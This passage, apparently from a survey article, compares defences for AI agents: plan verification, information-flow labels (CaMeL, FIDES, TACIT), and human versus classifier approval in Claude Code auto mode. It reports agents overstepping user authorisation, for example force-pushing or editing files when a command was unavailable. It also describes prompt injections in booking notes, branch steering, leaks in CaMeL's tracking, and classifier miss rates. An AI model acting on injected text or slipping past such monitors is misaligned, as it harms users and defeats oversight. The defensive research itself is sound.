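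The absence of violations is little evidence that the rules were right. The monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation, so a count of zero mainly shows that the monitor works. If everyone had overlooked a clause of the policy, breaking it would not have counted as a violation. A model drafted the rules, and He and colleagues then validated them by hand, clause by clause, against each policy. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 rules. While auditing the results, they corrected some rules and added others that were missing.

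The violations recorded for the alternatives also include skipped checks that may have made no difference. In one airline run without a guardrail, the agent cancelled two bookings without calling the tool that checks for flown flights. The run still received full marks on the benchmark because cancelling was the expected outcome.

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline desk:

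| | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, unverified | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Plus verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Plus reusable sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Plus monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan prevented only a few violations, and the monitor stopped the rest. The table has no row for a monitor without a plan, so the closest comparison is with AgentSpec, an earlier system that applies rules to each call. In five repeated runs on the airline desk with GPT-5.4-mini, with three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Having a plan seems to help a good deal in retail, but the evidence that verifying it helps is weaker.

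Planning also changes the cost per task. On the airline desk, the average with Opus rose from $0.32 to $0.80, because the model writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, it fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

If a service desk's procedures rarely change, developers could write the cancellation plan once, verify it and have someone read it. That would avoid most of the expense, and the reader might notice the missing ground for cancelling.

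### Assuming that the model does its step

Some steps have no exact rule, such as working out from a passenger's message why they want to cancel. A proof about the whole workflow therefore has to assume something about their results. Soteria lets a plan include a condition that the model's answer must meet, for example that it selects at least one flight with enough seats. The proof assumes this condition holds, and the software tests it during the run. If the model's answers keep failing the test, the run halts.

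Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, rely on this kind of assumption for every model step. A model reads the instructions for each step and writes down a precondition and a postcondition. The assumption, which they call LLMExec, is that a step whose precondition holds can produce a result that satisfies its postcondition. If Π is what holds before step v, and Π′ is what holds afterwards:

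Π ⊨ pre(v) ⇒ ∃Π′: Π′ = LLM(v, Π) ∧ Π′ ⊨ post(v)

The proof language Lean then checks that each step's precondition follows from what earlier steps guarantee. If the refund step needs an amount and no earlier step guarantees one, the workflow fails the check. The conditions can also describe which information each step receives. In one workflow for repairing software, a step had to verify a fix without access to the evidence it needed. The same check could reveal that the airline's approver never sees the booking record.

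In a workflow that passes, if every step meets its postcondition, the next step has what it needs. The formula encodes only that a model step can succeed, so the proof shows only that a good run is possible. The result of an actual run is guaranteed only if every step in that run met its postcondition.

The proof gives no protection if a step doesn't do what it is supposed to. Suppose the first step misreads the reservation number JK9O19 and returns the number of another real booking. A later step that requires only a valid reservation number will accept it, and the workflow could cancel the wrong person's flight without breaking any condition that code can test.

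Workflows that pass the check still seem to perform better. Wang and colleagues had a model generate candidate workflows, then picked three that passed and three that failed for each of two benchmarks. Averaged over five models, the passing workflows solved 58.3% of 50 hard software problems, and the failing ones solved 43.5%. On questions about AI research papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. Because each group had only three workflows, some of the difference may come from other features. For instance, the passing software workflows also tended to have better retry loops.

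Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 of the model-written conditions by hand and found 36 errors (2.5%), nearly all of them conditions that were too loose. Correcting the errors did not change which workflows passed.

Lean4Agent examines the record of a run afterwards to check whether the assumption held. Lean or ordinary code tests the conditions that are precise enough, and a second model judges those that exist only in English. In one run of a workflow that had passed the proof, the step for verifying a software fix treated it as verified even though tests were still failing. The failing tests made the error easy to locate, but an airline would have no comparable evidence that the model had misread a passenger's reason for cancelling.

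## Type checkers and labels that track where data may flow

A monitor in front of the refund tool might see the same call, `refund(JK9O19, 408)`, in two runs. In one, the agent took the amount from the booking's payment field. In the other, it followed a note in the same record with an instruction to refund $408. A permission that depends only on the call must treat both runs alike. The message to the partner hotel raises the same difficulty, because the airline wants to know whether the passenger's illness influenced the wording. NOMOS partly addressed this for payments by requiring that the user had named the payee or paid them before. Information-flow control is more general. It attaches labels to data and updates them as the workflow copies, combines and acts on the data.

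### Labels on a short airline program

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. A secrecy label marks data as public or secret. A trust label marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. When a step combines data, the result is secret if any input was secret, and untrusted if any input was untrusted.

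Suppose the airline trusts the payment field and the passenger's own messages, but not the free-text note, which outside travel agents can edit. It also wants to keep the passenger's reason for cancelling from the hotel. A short program for one cancellation then looks like this:

| Step | Secrecy | Trust | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fare` = amount in the payment field | public | trusted | – |
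| `reason` = passenger's reason | secret | trusted | – |
| `note` = free-text note | public | untrusted | – |
| `summary` = a model's summary of `reason` and `note` | secret | untrusted | – |
| `refund(fare)` | public | trusted | allowed |
| `send(hotel, summary)` | secret | untrusted | blocked |

The decision to make a call needs a label too. If a model reads the note and then decides to issue the refund, the decision is untrusted, even though the $408 came from the payment field. Costa and colleagues propose two basic policies. An action with consequences, such as a refund, may go ahead only if both the decision and the arguments are trusted. A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. A secrecy label can list the permitted readers. If the airline, passenger and insurer may read the reason, and the airline, passenger and hotel may read the booking, only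 the airline and passenger may read a text that combines the two.

Labels on values alone miss indirect flows, such as the waived fee that reveals a passenger's illness to the hotel. Noninterference means that secrets have no effect on what outsiders observe. A tracker that aims for it must also label the branch the program is in and apply that label to everything the program does there.

### Scala code that the compiler rejects

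A compiler can do some of this work before the code runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the agent writes short Scala programs instead of issuing tool calls one at a time. TACIT runs a program only if it compiles.

The method relies on capabilities, which are values that let the code holding them do something, such as write to a particular file. An experimental feature of Scala 3 records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use. The type `String ->{f} Unit` describes a function that takes text, returns no useful value and may use the file `f`. The type `String -> String` lists no capabilities, so a function of this type, which programmers call pure, can compute a new text but cannot write to a file or contact anyone.

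Secret data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`, and the agent's code can work on the contents only by handing the wrapper a pure function. For the airline, this would work as follows:

1. The program fetches the passenger's reason, which has the type `Classified[String]`.
2. It asks the wrapper to apply a function that turns the reason into "waive the fee" or "charge the fee". The function is pure, so the compiler accepts it, and the result stays in a wrapper.
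3. It tries to send the result to the hotel. The sending method expects ordinary text, so the compiler rejects the program.
4. It tries instead to send the message from inside the function. The function now uses the capability to contact the hotel, so it is no longer pure, and the compiler rejects this version too.

The wrapper blocks both the direct and the indirect flow. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents, but the agent's model receives only `Classified(****)`. The agent can still pass a secret document to a separate, trusted model, which returns a summary in a wrapper.

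Full Scala has features that would defeat this scheme. For example, a type cast can make the compiler treat a function that sends messages as a pure one. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids unchecked casts and reflection (code that inspects and manipulates other code at run time), and allows only safe library functions. A programmer can mark a library module as safe after checking it by other means, and the compiler accepts the marking without verifying it. The trusted base also includes the compiler, TACIT's own library, the software that runs the programs, and the trusted model. The underlying type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues have not yet proved that safe mode provides the promised guarantees.

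They tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of access keys and confidential documents. Twelve ordinary tasks, each combined with ten planted attacks, made 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user asked for the secrets outright or under a pretext. These are the numbers of trials in which a secret reached the agent's output:

| | Wrapped secrets | Unwrapped secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, planted attacks | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
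| Claude Sonnet 4.6, user requests | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5, planted attacks | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5, user requests | 0 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

Sonnet resisted all the planted attacks without the compiler's help, so those trials provide little evidence about the wrapper. The wrapper also redacts the same output that the test inspects, so a working implementation should produce zero leaks. The agents' performance on ordinary tasks is more informative. With wrapped secrets, Sonnet still completed 99.2% of them and MiniMax 90.0%.

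Writing Scala did not seem to hold agents back on τ²-bench's customer-service tasks either. Three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better than with ordinary tool calls on both the airline and retail tasks. At most 7.9% of their code snippets needed another attempt after a compiler error. On a set of programming tasks, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. But the airline test measured only whether agents can work by writing Scala. The cancellation method accepts any reservation number, so a program that cancels an already flown booking still compiles.

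Odersky and colleagues leave some channels through which data can leak. How long a function spends on secret data, and whether it finishes, can reveal something about that data. If the agent may start an outside program, the compiler cannot check what that program does. TACIT also does not stop untrusted text from influencing the agent; it only prevents the agent from using capabilities it does not hold. An airline agent with permission to issue refunds could read the note, follow its instruction and write a refund program that compiles.

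### A type that only the booking record can produce

Types can also address part of this problem. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have agents write programs in Haskell, a language whose types show whether a program can affect anything outside itself. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography whose entries must all come from a particular database. The library defines a type for trusted entries, and only its database lookup can create a value of that type. The agent can sort and filter the entries, but the function that writes the bibliography will not accept any that the agent made up.

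An airline could use the same technique to enforce property 2, that the refund amount comes from the booking record. Only the booking lookup would produce a value of type `Fare`, and the refund tool would accept nothing else. A program that tried to refund an amount the model made up, such as $480, would not compile. A fare from a different passenger's booking would still pass the type check unless the type also recorded the reservation number.

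The agent's program can call other agents, and the compiler enforces the same or stricter limits on them. The code around the agent is also written in Haskell, so the type checker covers the retry logic and the connections between agents, which other systems often leave unchecked.

Often nobody knows the right label until the data arrives, for example when the agent opens a web page. For these cases, Zhou and colleagues reuse an existing Haskell library that tracks labels while the program runs. The program's current label becomes more restrictive with everything the program reads, and the library blocks any write the label forbids.

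### A planner that never reads the note

Two systems from 2025 track labels entirely at run time. Both use one model to plan and another to read untrusted text, an arrangement the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, the planning model writes a complete Python program before anyone fetches any data. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the planner sees only the user's request and trusted information such as descriptions of the tools. A cancellation would go roughly like this:

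1. The planning model writes a program that fetches the booking, determines whether a permitted reason applies, and then either cancels and refunds or refuses.
2. An interpreter runs the program. The planner never sees the booking.
3. Where the program has to interpret text, such as an insurance document, it calls a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
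4. The interpreter records which data each value depends on, and checks the airline's policies before every tool call.

A note in the booking cannot add a step to the program, because the program is written before the interpreter fetches the note. Untrusted text can still affect which branch the program takes. If a forged document causes the quarantined model to classify the passenger's reason as covered by the insurance, the program will go on to the refund. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They do not count it as a violation of CaMeL's guarantee, because the refund was one of the planned outcomes, though an airline probably would.

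FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask the quarantined model about it. It may also open the variable, but from then on its decisions count as untrusted. The quarantined model can answer with a yes or no, or with an item from a fixed list, and a policy may let the planner act on such an answer. These short answers leave little room for a hidden instruction, but a wrong one can still do harm, for example by approving a refund for a passenger who doesn't qualify.

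### Flows that CaMeL missed

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not cover indirect flows. They argue that blocking these flows would forbid nearly all calls with publicly visible effects after the agent has read something secret. CaMeL tries to cover indirect flows, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter misses some.

CaMeL's interpreter can mislabel a variable when the program skips a branch. Suppose the variable starts as public, and a branch that depends on a secret may change it. The interpreter raises the variable's label only if that branch runs. If the program skips the branch, the variable stays labelled public, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting untrusted text into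 a longer string made the result count as trusted.

CaMeL's retries also leak information. When an attempt fails, CaMeL has the planner try again, and the code that manages the retries runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal at most one yes-or-no fact about it. Most such systems tolerate a leak of that size, but repeated attempts can reveal several facts. CaMeL limits what its error messages contain, but without a formal guarantee.

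Attack tests did not reveal these faults in CaMeL's interpreter. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks, it resisted the attack in all 588 runs that finished, but those attacks did not use the faults. CaMeL had no proof that its tracking was sound, and trying to write one might well have exposed the skipped branch.

In the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, every value has a label. The interpreter stops the run if a branch that depends on a secret would change the public conversation with the model. Garby and colleagues proved in Lean, a proof language, that every program in the calculus satisfies a form of noninterference, including programs that a model writes during the run. This property allows a secret to influence whether a run finishes, but nothing else that an outsider can observe.

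They also prove how much this exception can reveal. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the visible outcomes under two different secrets, and let div be the probability that a run doesn't finish. Then:

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

Δ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all visible outcomes. If the airline's workflow gets stuck in 2% of runs for ill passengers and in 4% for other passengers, Δ is at most 0.03. If every run finishes, the hotel learns nothing.

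Garby and colleagues then used this language to build an agent called Randori, which handles retries differently. The model first tests its program in an artificial world with made-up data and corrects it there. Only the finished program touches the real accounts, so the failed attempts cannot depend on real secrets. The proofs still assume that the developer labels every data source correctly and puts a check in front of every sensitive tool.

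A guarantee that holds for one agent can also fail when several agents work together. Suppose the airline's main agent includes the booking note in a request to a second agent that writes to passengers. The second agent's planner treats the whole request as trusted, including the note. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents with an untrusted data source has this weakness. They fix it by sending instructions and data separately and using an interpreter to reject any instruction that contains the result of a tool call. In their tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without these defences, so the benchmark can no longer show much about the strongest models.

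### Why labels spread

Combining data can add restrictions but never remove them. Restrictions accumulate even more with models because they mix everything they read, so a tracker normally gives a model's whole output the most restrictive labels of its inputs. If the airline's agent reads the note early in the conversation, the tracker treats all its later decisions as untrusted and the agent can no longer issue a refund, even if the note contains only "prefers a window seat".

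Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without any attacks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by an ordinary agent and by FIDES:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, labels and policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

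The hidden variables recover some of the lost tasks, except in travel, where the policies rarely interfere with an ordinary agent and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the remaining failures are intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policies are meant to prevent.

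CaMeL also reduces task completion. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. Even without policies, splitting the work between two models makes tasks harder to complete, because the planner must write code to process results it has not seen. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

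Later systems have reduced these losses. Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL. However, it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and it lets the planner "endorse" untrusted data, which means relabelling it as trusted. The planner chooses what to endorse before it reads any outside data. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, two other models each completed five or six fewer runs.

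Zhou and colleagues report that their Haskell system completed about twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies. To simulate the worst case, they also made each planted instruction the task of any agent that read it. Without policies, 16% to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, but the agents finished far fewer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, finished 312 tasks instead of 557.

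TACIT scores higher than CaMeL on some parts of the AgentDojo benchmark and lower on others. Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems as comparable, using the scores CaMeL's designers published for it. With the model o4-mini, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL completed 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1.4%. Differences this large probably depend as much on how well a model can use each system's programming language as on how the system controls data.

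*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES by giving the planner the labels and policies, so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. With the model o3-mini, the share of tasks completed without human approval rose from 50.1% to 59.1%. The planner can also ask a person to endorse data. If an email lists ten cancellations for a tour group, a person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, this system needed about half as many human decisions as FIDES (19.2 instead of 36.8 across all completed tasks) and finished almost as many tasks.

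No people took part in that test. Kolluri and colleagues counted the requests and assumed that a person would approve each one when the task succeeded. Endorsing an email also weakens protection more than approving a single action, because any instruction hidden in the email becomes trusted too.

### Who assigns the labels

None of these systems can determine who can edit the airline's booking notes, so someone has to find out and label the field accordingly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) counts the labels, and the software that carries them along, as part of the trusted base. A wrong label can therefore make the protection fail even if the tracker works perfectly. If the airline labels a note as trusted because it is in the airline's own database, an instruction that a travel agent wrote in the note can reach the refund tool without breaking any rule.

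Some labels are easy to justify. For example, an email's permitted readers can be its sender and recipients, and mail servers can often authenticate the sender's address. Other labels require a judgement about a whole business process. Labelling each field takes more work than labelling a whole record, but it keeps an untrusted note from making the fare in the same record untrusted too.

Published tests mostly avoid this difficulty. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. With these labels and their policies, they found no real successes among the attacks, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. This is good evidence that the enforcement works, but it does not show how often a company would label its fields correctly without a list of the attacks in advance.

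### A false statement with the right label

Labels record where data came from and who may read it, not whether it is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of three emails. One email contains an instruction to write an empty summary, and the quarantined model follows it. FIDES sends the result to the right person, and no policy blocks it, because the user asked for a message based on untrusted emails. A stricter policy could require the message's contents to be trusted, but then the agent could not summarise emails.

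Of 1,296 attacks attempted against Randori, two succeeded, and both were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had changed the file. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but also could not make the payment when the file was genuine. The CaMeL paper describes the same case and places it outside what the system is meant to prevent.

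Trusted data can also be false. If a clerk enters $480 in the payment field instead of $408, every label on the refund is still correct, but the passenger receives $72 too much.

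## People and a classifier approving the same commands

A graph search can prove that every refund passes through an approval step, but not that the staff member reads the refund before approving it. The best data on how people approve an agent's actions comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask the developer for permission before most of these actions. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default, where a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, decides instead. To justify the change, Anthropic compared the classifier with people who judged the same commands.

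### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of 1,053 paid professional testers, supplied by a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

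The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only 6 that a tester had blocked, though it and the testers both allowed another 110.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so part of the decline may reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt rather than fatigue.

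These results cover only misses, so the classifier's false-alarm rate has to come from Anthropic's earlier tests.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many routine actions tend to stop paying attention to each one, a problem engineers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting a task.

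The 97% is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar automated reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approves around 99% of the requests it receives, even though it cannot get tired. The comparison with plans is also uneven, since a developer may reject a safe plan to get a different design. But the comparison does show that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them.

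Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them turned off. Almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules cover every Python command, which in practice allows almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI.

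*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging files. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A staff member who approves hundreds of airline refunds a day, nearly all of them correct, works under similar conditions.

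### What the classifier reads

Many actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent needs no review to read or search files, or to do anything the user's narrower rules allow. It can also edit most files inside the project without review, because developers can inspect those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

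The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software first removes the agent's explanations, because an agent might write "this is safe because the user already approved it", which could lead the classifier to approve an unsafe command. It also removes tool results, where prompt injections usually arrive. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still check the attempt against the user's messages, which contain no such request.

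The classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted when Anthropic included the explanations and tool results in its input. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier can't check facts that appear only in tool results. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named it, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. In the airline's workflow, it would receive `refund(JK9O19, 480)` but not the $408 in the booking record. The NOMOS gate can safely receive tool results because its rules are ordinary code, which doesn't follow instructions written in a booking note.

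Anthropic has since returned a few facts to the classifier, using ordinary software to collect them. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code checks for unsaved changes to a project before a command that could discard them, and shows the classifier the result. An airline could supply the recorded fare in the same way, though comparing two amounts doesn't require a model.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the model goes through the same material again and reasons before deciding. The second stage can cancel a block but never add one, so it lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate. Anthropic published these figures in March 2026:

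| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Missed, 52 real overreaching actions | Missed, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage's 8.5% false-alarm rate would be very annoying for a coding agent that takes thousands of actions, but an airline might prefer to use that stage alone for refunds. If the rates carried over, it would send roughly one refund in twelve to staff and miss fewer bad ones than the full classifier.

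When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

### A request mistaken for consent

The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The 17% miss rate amounts to about nine actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

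In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the history of the code and which the user had not mentioned. Similarly, a passenger who writes "please sort out my trip" has not agreed to a cancellation, so this classifier would be weakest at checking the airline's property 6, that the passenger really confirmed.

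Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. To give consent under the current documentation, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough without the branch name. Each approval normally covers one action. The airline could adopt the same standard for its agent, though the model may not always apply it.

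### How much the comparison proves

Anthropic tested its own product and published the results when it made that product the default. The testers also had little reason to be careful, because they were not protecting their own code and a command that deletes everything in a temporary test environment does little harm. Developers with access to their company's customer database would probably check commands more carefully.

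The choice of commands may have favoured the classifier too. A dangerous command that replaces an unrelated prompt has no connection with what the tester asked for, so a classifier that compares actions with requests should spot it easily. The March misses mostly involved actions that the user had partly asked for.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users may have chosen manual approval for riskier tasks, and a model graded the harm.

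Two outside groups also tested the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across attacks Anthropic had seen and attacks it had not. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts on Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks turned off, so this result mostly reflects the models' own resistance.

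The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation. His example of a hard case is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before the tests, which looks like ordinary preparation.

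These weaknesses probably affect the size of the gap more than its direction. The classifier's lead of 75 percentage points is large, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how well people do when they are looking for threats.

### People who know what to look for

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players know that some commands are threats, and about 34% are. Over 40,000 runs, the average player missed about a third of the threats, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting every file on the computer.

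This vigilance also led players to block safe commands. For example, they blocked a harmless command that deletes old build files 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking at most 20% of safe commands.

The players benefited from frequent threats as well as from the warning. Psychologists have found that people miss rare targets far more often than common ones, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that this applies even to trained radiologists and airport security staff. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in at most 10% of trials. Of seven remedies tested in one set of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. An airline could try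 this by occasionally giving its staff a batch of refunds with many planted errors.

What the prompt shows also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, half of them unsafe:

| The reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
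| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the last step of the improvement could be due to chance. Even the best version let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half the requests were unsafe.

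Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested letting a model pick out the doubtful actions and leave the decision to a person. People from outside the software industry supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Those who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked only 53.9% of the seven.

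The model had therefore found every overreaching action, but people approved almost half of them. All groups saw the same plain description of each action, so the prompts didn't show which ones the model had flagged. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. More than 80% of both groups let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. An airline that sends only doubtful refunds to its staff should probably tell them what looks wrong with each one.

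### Ambiguous requests

An independent test of auto mode found a much higher miss rate than any of Anthropic's tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not. The tasks were deleting old branches of code, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old files (Machine Heart, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*). Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of those (81.0%) through.

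Part of the difference from the 17% that Anthropic reported comes from file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. They made up 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 115 misses. The agent often edited a file to get the same result when the usual command was unavailable. Developers can inspect these edits later, but that may be too late if an edit has already changed a running system.

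Second, the requests concentrated on the kind of decision the classifier already found hard. For example, a user who says "cancel my job" has agreed to a cancellation, but not to cancelling whichever job has the most similar name. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did review and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's.

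A miss rate is an average over a particular collection of violations, so a collection with more hard cases gives a higher rate. The published figures for auto mode vary accordingly:

| Violations tested | Missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data, March | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August | 11% |
| Real overreaching actions, March | 17% |
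| Ambiguous requests, actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 81.0% |

Anthropic also changed the classifier between March and August, so the rates come from different versions. None of them would apply directly to an airline. The airline's agent has little to guess if most passengers write "cancel JK9O19", but if many have two bookings and write "cancel my flight", the last two rows are a better warning than the first four.

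### What approval of a single command can establish

Sometimes a command lacks the information an approver needs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes the results of an earlier build and then builds the program again. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the same command can remove only old build results in one project and the source code as well in another.

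Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each paired with a safe task that had the same request and command. With auto mode using another company's model as its classifier, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the commands. Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated environment, shows a model what changed, and undoes the changes if the model rejects them. It reduced the figure to 7.8% and blocked only 1% of the safe tasks. Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the isolated environment, such as a refund sent to a bank, but an airline could make its refund tool preview the effect before any money moves.

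Earlier steps can also turn a harmless-looking command into a violation. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so the problem can be seen only in the file's history. The airline's property 4, that passenger data reaches no outside address, could fail in the same way if a file for an approved partner contained passport numbers.

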